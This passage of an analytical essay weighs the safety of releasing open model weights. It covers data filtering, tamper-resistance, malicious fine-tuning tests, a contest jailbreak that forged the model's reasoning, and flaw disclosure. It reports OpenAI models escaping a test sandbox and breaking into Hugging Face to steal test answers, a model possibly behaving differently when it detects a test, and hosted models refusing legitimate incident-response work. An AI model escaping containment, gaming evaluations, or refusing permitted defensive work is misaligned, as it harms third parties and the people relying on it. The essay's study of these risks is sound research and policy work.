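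Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 abstracts of biology papers to create questions that were hard for non-experts to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A misuser could therefore paste in a paper or connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the misuser could also just read the paper, so the model would add little. That is convincing when the misuser needs a single fact, but less so when the model can compare twenty papers and find the mistake in a procedure.

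### Safeguards added after training

A safeguard called circuit breaking helps with this weakness. It trains a finished model so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles the model's internal signals. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, it stopped models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

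Circuit breaking is fragile on its own, and training on even the Wikipedia text quickly undid it. Unlearning has the same problem. Developers have tried to solve it with tamper-resistant training, which simulates attacks on the model while adjusting its weights to withstand them. TAR, a prominent method of this kind, appeared in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using it because it was expensive and delicate. They also cite two later evaluations, by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in other areas.

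Casper and colleagues found this pattern across such defences, which lasted much longer in their inventors' tests than in other people's. A likely reason is that training a finished model rarely removes knowledge from it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes the change as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain. A little more training can uncover those abilities, whereas a filtered model has much less to uncover.

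However, filtering was tested by the same researchers who developed it, and they warn that other attacks would probably extract more from their models than theirs did. They also added documents containing false biology, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further, but this often raised the models' scores.

### Removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one version for the public and others for approved specialists, but each would need its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get all the versions from one run. The work is a collaboration between the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic.

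They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. The output of such a layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

In this equation, h is the signal entering the layer, E₁ is the large shared core, and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process the text. Training always adjusts the module, but in the main experiment it adjusted the core only about half the time. Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects mostly in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

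Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One run produced results close to those of five separately filtered models. Each model's score on a subject is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on that subject equally well, so a model that scores 0.60 matches an ordinary one 60% of the way through training.

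The modules removed knowledge better than filtering when half the training documents had no subject label. Removed subjects scored 0.60 on average with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because the filter let the unlabelled documents through. This is encouraging, since no filter catches everything in a collection the size of the web. Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English, so a score of 0.60 does not necessarily mean that much of the removed knowledge remains. In separate experiments with complete labels, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as models grew to five billion weights.

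For an open release, a developer could delete the modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers. In its reply to the open letter of July 2026, Anthropic mentions this research as possibly promising for open-weight models. But Roland and colleagues attacked their main models with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic says it has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

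### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Much dangerous biology consists of precise, rarely documented facts. The mutations that let a certain virus spread through the air, for instance, appear in a small number of papers, and a model can do most other things without knowing them.

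Hacking overlaps far more with useful work. To repair the program that copies in a name without checking whether it fits into 64 characters, a model has to notice the missing check, and an attacker needs it to notice the same thing. A developer could remove articles about famous attacks from the training data, but removing all the code from which a model learns to spot such mistakes would leave it a poor programmer. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a harmful ability from a wanted one if the two overlap substantially. Their cybersecurity result doesn't test this, because the module learned from research papers and they measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems.

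Still, hacking and programming are different skills. Kimi K3 trailed frontier models by much more in hacking than in general ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack in 41 test tasks, while the strongest proprietary models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. Training on hacking tasks seems to matter. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities.

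A developer can leave out this practice, but someone with the weights can add it later. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much difference adding it would make.

### Training a model for harm before release

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that developers usually test how often an open model refuses dangerous requests, even though a determined attacker would modify the model first. For their experiment, they imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could train the model further but could not train one like it from scratch.

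The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its abilities. They then trained it on biology with access to a web browser. To train it in hacking, they used 264 practice challenges that involved breaking into a deliberately weak program or decoding a hidden message.

The model improved substantially in biology, mostly because it stopped refusing and could search the web. Web search can supply what the weights lack, a weakness that O'Brien and colleagues also found in filtered models. Even so, the model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 on only one of four in-house biology tests, by one point. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528.

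The hacking practice slightly improved the model's results on professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the model failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general shortcomings, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too soon. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about later models, because a model that manages its time well might gain much more from the same practice.

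The experiment also gives a less encouraging result for filtering. OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well in biology. The models may differ in other ways, so this is not a clean comparison. The result is still compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every paper that mentions a fact, but a model can learn the fact if half of those papers remain.

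### Compared with what?

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. An internal advisory group concluded that the model did not reach that level. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

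Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models for harm in this comparison, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This made gpt-oss seem to add more to attackers' capabilities than it did. Fine-tuning the rival models too would have strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss.

The more serious problem is that each release changes what the next one is compared with. If developers regard a three-point gain on a test of dangerous ability as insignificant, ten releases in a row could raise the best open model's score by 30 points without any developer finding a significant increase. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The standard can also move quickly. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in its cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

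Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's standard a moving target and object that the company applied its own rules without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. If the next developer uses those releases as its baseline, careful testing may show only that a less careful company has already released a similarly capable model.

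Any such test is also limited to the methods of its time. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly small sets of training examples, and they say better tools and data might extract more capability from the model. If someone finds a much better way to train gpt-oss for biology in 2027, OpenAI can't undo the release.

### What refusals reveal about GLM-5.2

The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This sounds much more alarming than OpenAI's results.

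The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, got more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones.

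The wording of the tasks may explain the difference. If SaferAI's tasks also lacked an openly malicious purpose, the two sets of results agree fairly well. A model that refuses only when users admit to a criminal purpose doesn't protect much, though a stricter model would also refuse security staff who need the same help.

CAISI points out that neither test measures what someone could do with the model after removing its refusals. By the standard of Wallace and colleagues, even a perfect refusal score would be little evidence about the risk of releasing the weights. OpenAI's kind of test is more relevant to assessing the risk from a fraudster with a private copy, while refusal tests are more relevant to a bank that runs the model as a public chatbot.

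Safety work before release is most useful to users like the bank. CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 public attacks worked. An automated search for new attacks took longer to succeed than against other open-weight models, though not as long as against American hosted ones. A hospital that downloads GLM-5.2 gets this resistance with the weights and has no reason to remove it.

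### How AISI rates the methods

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates two methods among the most important available to developers: curating the training data, to reduce the risk, and auditing the model with full access to its weights, to measure it. The paper recommends that these audits include malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did. It rates current tamper-resistant training much lower and says a few dozen examples can undo it in minutes. It also lists the simpler option of not publishing the weights of high-risk models.

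The ratings are the researchers' best guesses, and the institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its high opinion of filtering is not fully independent. But the preference for full-access audits does not rest on the ratings alone, because an auditor who can only send prompts to an open-weight model has less access than the people who will misuse it.

Audits also take time. Axios reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while giving selected security partners early access. If 100 people each spent 80 hours testing the model in the earlier example, with k = 10 and 10,000 hours of prior testing, their 8,000 hours would reduce its failure rate from one per 1,000 hours of searching to one per 1,800. In the same example, the copy that received every fix from a million hours of testing failed once per 100,000 hours.

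### A substitute for repair

To match that repaired copy without more testing, the developer would have to start with a much better model, with a k of 0.1 instead of 10. Each tenfold range of failure rates would then contain about a quarter of a flaw on average, which is too few for Anderson's statistics to work. The symmetry result would therefore not apply to a model good enough to do without repair.

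Filtering doesn't fully fit the equations either, because it leaves the jailbreaks in place and makes the answers they produce less useful. It could still make a release acceptable, at least for biology. But in Anderson's argument, openness helps defenders because outsiders' testing improves the program that attackers later face. With filtering, the developer and its chosen auditors do the work before outsiders get the weights. A hosted model can have the same filtered data and audits, and its provider can still repair it after release.

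## Does public study of one released model make later models safer?

Outsiders who study a released model can't repair the copies people already have, but its developer and other companies can use their findings to train later models. This includes companies that host their models without releasing the weights. This is the best case for applying the open-source argument to weights, because models in general can become more reliable with each generation even though existing copies may stay as flawed as they were at release.

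Public study of a released model makes later models safer only if people report the flaws they find, developers act on the reports, and the fixes work on a model with new weights. Software developers seldom worry whether a fix will carry over, because a new version of a program usually keeps most of the old code, including the repaired lines.

### How much has to carry over

Anderson's equations can be extended to two generations of a model. In the earlier invented example, k was 10 and people tested the model for a million hours in total. Suppose its successor also has k = 10 and gets 10,000 hours of testing before release. Let c be the share of the successor's flaws that the old model would also have had, and suppose the developer has fixed every one of these that testers found. These old flaws have had 1,010,000 hours of testing and the new ones only 10,000, so the successor's failure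 rate is

ck/1,010,000 + (1 − c)k/10,000

| Share of flaws in common with the old model (c) | Average search for a new attacker |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 hours |
| 50% | 2,000 hours |
| 90% | 9,200 hours |
| 99% | 50,500 hours |
| 100% | 101,000 hours |

The new flaws soon cause most of the successor's failures. If the two models have 90% of their flaws in common, the successor is only about nine times as reliable as it would have been had its developer learned nothing from the old model, even though the old model had 100 times as much testing.

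New code also brings new flaws, and the improvement that Shi and colleagues found in OpenBSD and Firefox came from repairing old code. A model trained from scratch has no old weights to repair, but its developer can still reuse data, training methods and filters, so c need not be zero. It may vary between kinds of flaw. Between Grok 4.3 and 4.5, for example, only the universal jailbreaks for biology disappeared.

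### Fixes that survive retraining

A developer can turn a reported jailbreak into a test for every later model. It can also reuse the examples it used to train better behaviour, or apply an existing filter to a new model. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss when it reused the filters that had removed hazardous material from GPT-4o's training data. It carried that safeguard over from a hosted model to an open one, and nobody outside the company needed GPT-4o's weights.

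Jailbreaks in less common languages show how outside research might make later models safer. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language that is rare in its training data. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence from models' internals that the mechanism behind refusals is largely the same across languages, but that models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones less reliably outside English. Safety training in more languages reduces the problem, and a developer can reuse the training examples for the next model. Zingg and colleagues don't say which products have benefited from this.

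### Research that depended on published weights

Zingg and colleagues, citing eight works, say that much of what researchers know about the security of language models came from work on open-weight models that they also applied to closed ones. This is good evidence that open weights have added to shared knowledge, but weaker evidence that they have improved safeguards, because a company may learn of a weakness without fixing it.

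Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked at papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight families of open models, and found about 250 that used a model in a way that required its weights. In another 137 papers, which used closed models, the researchers did almost nothing but enter prompts. Fine-tuning a model or examining its internal signals usually required the weights, although some hosted services allow a limited form of both. GPT-2, whose larger versions OpenAI at first held back, became a common research subject. Miller and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on it, 49 of which needed the weights.

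Miller and colleagues chose these papers because the research used model weights, so the numbers don't measure what share of safety research depends on weights. They also didn't trace any of the papers to a safeguard in use.

Researchers could do some of this work without public weights. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained their own models to test data filtering. Miller and colleagues note that companies could in theory offer much deeper access to hosted models, but that concerns about revenue and intellectual property discourage them. Public weights also let researchers repeat experiments on an unchanged model, which is impossible with a hosted version once the provider retires it. And outsiders can study public weights without the developer's permission. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the study of flaws, and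 that developers have told some researchers to redact their findings.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety tool consisting of two classifiers that it made by further training its open-weight gpt-oss models. The classifiers label content using a policy that the user supplies, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). A discussion forum could write its own rule about self-harm and have the classifier check posts against it. OpenAI already had the gpt-oss weights, so it could have built the classifiers without publishing those weights. Releasing the classifiers mainly helps other organisations, which can run and adapt them. ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open safety tools, held an event with OpenAI and Hugging Face where some of the 75 participants tried to jailbreak the tool.

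Public research plausibly leads to safeguards in commercial products, but the link is poorly documented. A company can adopt an idea without saying where it came from, so the benefit may be larger than anyone can prove.

### The gpt-oss contest

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and, on the same day, launched a public contest to find flaws in it on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The prize fund was $500,000, and Turkmenportal (2025) reported that ten winning teams would receive $50,000 each. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that participants had three weeks to submit up to five new problems in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. The suggested topics included deception, sabotage and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Experts from OpenAI and other laboratories judged how severe, widespread, new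 and reproducible each problem was.

The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German research centre MCML. MCML's team had studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model reasoning about whether to answer. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI oversight tools and was one of the ten winners, pointed out flaws in the systems that people build around a model.

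ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, describes a particularly useful entry by Charles Ye and a teammate. Ye's team added a passage to a request that imitated the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The passage contained an invented policy, such as a rule that users with a lucky coin may receive restricted information. This got past the model's rules about whose instructions take priority. To find out why, the team trained a classifier on the model's internal signals to tell a user's words from the model's own reasoning. The classifier put the forged passage with the model's reasoning.

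The team needed the weights to do this, but the attack also worked on o4-mini, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted model. This finding could help with later models because it explains why a whole family of attacks works. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports a similar result from 313 attacks on gpt-oss-20b, in which the model internally represented forged reasoning much more like its own reasoning than like a user's message.

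ndurner, who was also an honorable mention in the contest, submitted evidence that gpt-oss may behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. If so, developers of later models can't assume that a good test result predicts how a model will behave in ordinary use.

It is less clear whether the contest led to repairs. ndurner's account of the closing workshop, where 15 teams presented their work, doesn't mention any change OpenAI made in response. OpenAI may have used the entries to train later models without announcing it, but if so, outsiders can't tell which findings led to a fix or whether the fix worked.

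OpenAI left a better record of its response to a smaller group of reviewers. Before the release, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commented on how OpenAI had tested what attackers could do with gpt-oss. In the model's documentation, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had implemented and those it had not adopted. METR (2025) also published an account of the response, which said that OpenAI had added results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing, but had not published clear criteria for its "High" level of danger. OpenAI told METR that it decided through "a holistic process". This review did not depend on public weights, but its effects are much easier for readers to check.

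The contest could also have provided evidence about whether testers were running out of flaws. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another independently finds 20, and 10 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so if all flaws are equally easy to find, it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 40. If the teams find no flaws in common, the total could be far larger. But the judges rewarded novelty, which gave teams little reason to report flaws that others were likely to find too.

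### Starting again with each model

OpenAI's bounty programmes for hosted models show how testing restarts with each generation. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. Seven weeks later, its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only GPT-5. Both offered rewards for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A later programme covered only GPT-5.6.

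It makes sense for OpenAI to test the model it is about to rely on. If it also published how many hours testers spent and how many of them succeeded, anyone could see whether successive models were getting harder to break. AISI's tests suggest that some hosted systems are getting harder to break, though partly because of protections outside the weights. Participants in the GPT-5.6 programme sign confidentiality agreements, so their findings may help OpenAI's next model without helping anyone else's. Participants in the gpt-oss contest could share their methods.

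### Reporting a flaw in a model

Hall and colleagues write that researchers who reported software flaws once faced frequent legal threats and attacks on their reputations, and some still do. Over several decades, software companies came to invite scrutiny, act on the reports and accept that researchers would publish them after a delay.

AI companies have only partly adopted this system. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The sample includes data science firms and makers of small applications, so it probably makes the leading developers look worse than they are. The companies with the clearest policies on AI flaws were typically model providers.

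The policies also covered prompt injection much more often than jailbreaking, in 71% of cases compared with 27%. This roughly matches who is harmed, since a jailbreak often harms neither the company nor its customers. Some companies fix jailbreaks that their policies exclude, but an outsider who finds one may not know where to report it or whether anyone will respond. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier team that told several providers of commercial language software about an attack using invisible characters. The team received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

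Researchers have proposed a standard format for AI flaw reports, legal protection for the people who submit them, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. Some proposals also cover bias and misuse, which ordinary software channels usually leave out. Relaying reports matters because several companies' models may have the same flaw. When someone finds a bug in Log4j, other companies can check whether their products contain the affected version. With a jailbreak, each company has to try it on its own models, and even if it fails, a slight variation might work.

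Open weights also change why a researcher would delay publishing an attack. The delay can't help fix copies that are never updated, but it can give providers of hosted models time to block the same attack and the developer time to protect the next model. The researcher could then publish an explanation of the weakness without the exact text of the attack, although a skilled attacker might be able to reconstruct that text.

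### When attackers learn too

Flaws that models share help attackers as well. Zingg and colleagues report that attacks developed with access to one model's weights can work on other models, sometimes even unrelated ones. An attacker can therefore practise on a downloaded model, where no provider is watching, and then try only the best attacks on a hosted one. Publishing a model's weights could make other companies' models less safe.

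Published safeguards carry a similar risk. Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that attacks succeed more often when the attacker has access to a model's guardrails, and that someone who knows how a developer filters its training data can design poisoned documents to evade the filter. A forum can inspect and adapt OpenAI's open classifier for its own use, but a spammer can download the same classifier and rewrite a message until it passes.

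Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how fast the defenders act. If a provider blocks a new attack within a day, attackers have little time to use it against the hosted model, but if the provider ignores the report, the research has mostly helped the attackers. Zingg and colleagues also point out that finding flaws currently depends mainly on how much computing power someone will pay for, and that attackers may pay more because they profit directly.

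### What knowledge can replace

Cryptographers can learn from a design's flaws before many people depend on it. Hall and colleagues describe NIST's public competitions for new encryption methods, in which anyone can study the candidates and try to break them. Researchers who broke one method, SIDH, noted that their attack also broke SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Such a discovery is useful because everyone can then choose a different design.

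Model developers, like cipher designers, can avoid approaches that failed before. But unlike a broken cipher, which has little use, a model with broken safeguards can still write code or explain chemistry.

For a hospital that uses an open-weight model to read its email, a better successor can be a reasonable substitute for a patch. The hospital remains exposed until it switches and may have to repeat its fine-tuning, but it then benefits from what researchers learned about the old model. If a new model comes out every six months, the hospital might wait about three months on average after someone discovers a flaw, plus the time it takes to switch. A company that patches its software within days is exposed for much less time.

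A fraudster can keep the old model, so safeguards in its successor matter only for crimes that the old one couldn't help with. If the successor's weights are public too, research on refusals offers little protection, because the fraudster can train the refusals away. Knowledge about what to leave out of the training data is more useful because it can limit the new model's abilities. The developer of a hosted successor can use both kinds of knowledge, along with filters that users can't switch off. Studying open weights may therefore do more to protect hosted models against misuse than to protect open-weight ones.

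## Do open models help the defenders of other systems as much as their attackers?

When a hospital technician uses an open-weight model to look for holes in the hospital's software, the hospital only has to patch its own software, which it wants to do. Nobody has to repair the model. Anderson's theorem therefore applies much better to this use of open weights than to the weights themselves.

### Ordinary software, searched faster

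The program under test is now ordinary code, which usually has many flaws. Programmers can fix most of them one at a time, and whoever runs the program normally wants the fixes. Since λ is the factor by which closing the source slows the search for flaws, a model that finds them five times faster acts like a λ of one fifth. If testers and attackers have both used the model from the start, λ cancels and the failure rate is still k/t.

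Models may also make it matter less whether a program's source is public. GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.4 for security work, can analyse compiled software without the source, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. If such tools make a binary almost as easy to search for vulnerabilities as source code, λ for closed software approaches 1, and keeping the source secret makes little difference to attackers or defenders.

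Volunteers neglect dull code such as smartcard drivers. AI models could also ease this problem, because testers can run a model on a driver as easily as on a web browser.

### The first wave of discoveries

In practice, testers haven't used the model from the start. In the earlier invented example, the hospital's software has had 10,000 hours of testing without the model. If the model makes the work five times faster, attackers' average search falls from 10,000 hours to 2,000. It returns to 10,000 once the hospital has tested for another 8,000 hours with the model and repaired every flaw it found.

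Suppose a supplier maintains 100 programs like the hospital's, each with k = 1, and tests each for 1,000 hours a month. After n months, testers will have found 100 ln(1 + 0.1n) flaws without the model, or 100 ln(1 + 0.5n) with it. The supplier's programmers can repair ten flaws a month.

| Month | Found that month without the model | Found that month with the model | Waiting for repair with the model |
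|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 41 | 31 |
| 4 | 7 | 18 | 70 |
| 8 | 6 | 11 | 81 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 75 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

The programmers need about 27 months to clear the queue with the model, whereas they keep up from the first month without it. If they repair flaws in the order they receive them, then after eight months an attacker with the model needs about 4,500 hours, rather than 10,000, to find a flaw in one of the programs.

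Anderson regarded delays like this as transient. But if a new model is five times faster again, the next 8,000 hours of testing on each program will reveal another 161 flaws. If models keep improving this quickly, the software may never reach the long run in which attackers and defenders gain equally.

The queue would be worse for a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings. Even paid maintainers may see bug reports as extra work, and Anderson suspected that some find ways, perhaps subconsciously, to limit how many they get. Some reports will also be wrong. If three mistaken reports arrive for every real flaw, the supplier's staff have to read about 160 reports in the first month.

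OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), which promotes the company's security programme, concedes that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization". Somebody still has to check whether attackers can exploit the flaw, then write a fix and deploy it. Models can help with the repairs too. If the supplier's programmers can repair 30 flaws a month with that help, they clear the queue early in the fourth month.

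Customers then have to install the fixes, and the Log4j downloads suggest that some will take years. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw, and a model that reads code quickly may help them exploit it before everyone has updated.

Defenders can start on the queue early if they get a hosted model before attackers get an equally good open-weight one. The low end of AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber ability is four months. With that head start, the supplier could raise the attackers' average search time from 2,000 hours to 6,000 by repairing every flaw its testers found. If it repaired only ten a month, the average would be about 3,000. The lag therefore helps defenders much less if they can't keep up with repairs.

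### How Hugging Face investigated its attacker

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used an open-weight model to investigate. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a more detailed timeline that the company published later.

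The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. The agent exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. One let it read files on a Hugging Face machine, including passwords and access tokens, and the other let it run its own code there. It then collected more credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. It opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with a hacking test.

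Hugging Face detected the break-in with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The company then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Most of these had failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The investigators still had to separate the failed actions from the ones that did damage, and some of the actions were decoys.

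Hugging Face first tried hosted models for the analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. Hugging Face says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini says the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that this approach was also slower and more expensive, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

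The investigators switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own computers. AI agents went through the whole log to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and distinguish real damage from decoys. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the code the attacker had encrypted. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

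On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

This is good evidence that defenders can need a model that doesn't refuse their work. It is much weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because a model that doesn't refuse is also useful to criminals. GLM-5.2 also didn't refuse when CAISI asked it to build attacks on browser software. In addition, GLM-5.2 helped only after the break-in, whereas the hospital example is about finding flaws before an attacker does.

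Hugging Face complained that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards blocked its own investigators. But OpenAI had reduced this attacker's safeguards for a test, and a criminal using the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to get past those safeguards. The estimate of time saved also comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Still, the company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

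### Would verified access have been enough?

AI companies now offer to relax some safeguards for defenders whose identity they have verified. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and later expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as Help Net Security reports. OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the attack, though Hugging Face could perhaps have joined earlier.

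Anthropic's programme would have helped less. Until October 2026 it covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, so it might have unlocked Opus, but not Fable, for Hugging Face. The expanded programme has three levels of access and includes Anthropic's most capable cyber models. Without approval, users can still check their own code for flaws, but safeguards may interrupt them when they analyse malware.

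Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days. If Hugging Face had applied under these rules on 13 July, the day the attack ended, it might have waited until 22 July for an answer, six days after it published its first findings. SANS, a security training organisation, concludes that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". But a company that plans far enough ahead to download and test GLM-5.2 can also apply for verified access before it needs it.

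Even then, the two options differ in who controls data and access. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data to monitor for misuse, although it exempts some organisations. It can also narrow or withdraw an organisation's access. A company that runs its own copy of GLM-5.2 avoids both problems, but it needs suitable computers and people who know how to use the model.

Smaller organisations may be better off with a hosted model and outside help. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded a programme in which approved security companies use its models for their customers. One version, Daybreak Blue, runs on GPT-5.6 Sol with lower safeguards. Its uses include malware analysis and incident response, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, according to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’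 Hands* (Mboizi, 2026). Its priorities include water systems, local governments and open-source software. When OpenAI announced a trial with local governments and water systems, it acknowledged that access is useful only if defenders have the training and support to use it, which is also true of downloaded weights.

Verified access is meant to give defenders a model that attackers don't have. The table shows the average time an attacker would need to find a flaw in the hospital's software after the hospital has tested it for another 8,000 hours and fixed everything it found.

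| | Attackers lack the model | Attackers have the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital has the model | 50,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Hospital lacks the model | 18,000 hours | 3,600 hours |

If attackers can't get an equally good model, verified access is better than open release for every hospital, including those the provider turns away. Attackers of those hospitals need 18,000 hours, compared with 10,000 if everyone has the model. But if attackers get such a model anyway, the hospitals without access are much worse off than under open release. Verified access therefore works best in the months before a comparable open-weight model comes out, and only if the provider can keep criminals out of the programme.

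### Counting attacks and repairs

Researchers have much better measurements of what open-weight models can do than of how people use them. GLM-5.3's high score in Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, doesn't show whether people use the model to break into systems or to find and fix flaws. 10a Labs' count of openly malicious programs shows that people are building them, but not how many attacks have succeeded because of them.

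Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, so it is hard to count real attacks by type of model. On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know whether its attacker was a hosted model or an open-weight one. It found out because OpenAI investigated its own models. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on a private computer, no provider would have had records to check. Lists of known attacks therefore probably undercount those that used open-weight models.

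The evidence for defence is also thin. Hugging Face's account is detailed but covers only one case. OpenAI's $1 billion is a spending figure and doesn't show how many flaws anyone has repaired. To compare the two sides, researchers would need to know how many flaws testers found with open-weight models, how many of those flaws attackers had found first, and how long users took to install the fixes.

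### Why biology may be different

In Anthropic's reply to the open letter, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Software companies can send out a patch within days, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and clinics.

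A model that speeds up research equally for both sides could still help attackers more. Suppose an attacker needs ten months of planning and two months of laboratory work, while defenders need two months to design a vaccine and 22 months to test, make and distribute it. A model that makes planning and design five times faster shortens the attack from 12 months to four, but it shortens the defence only from 24 months to 22.4.

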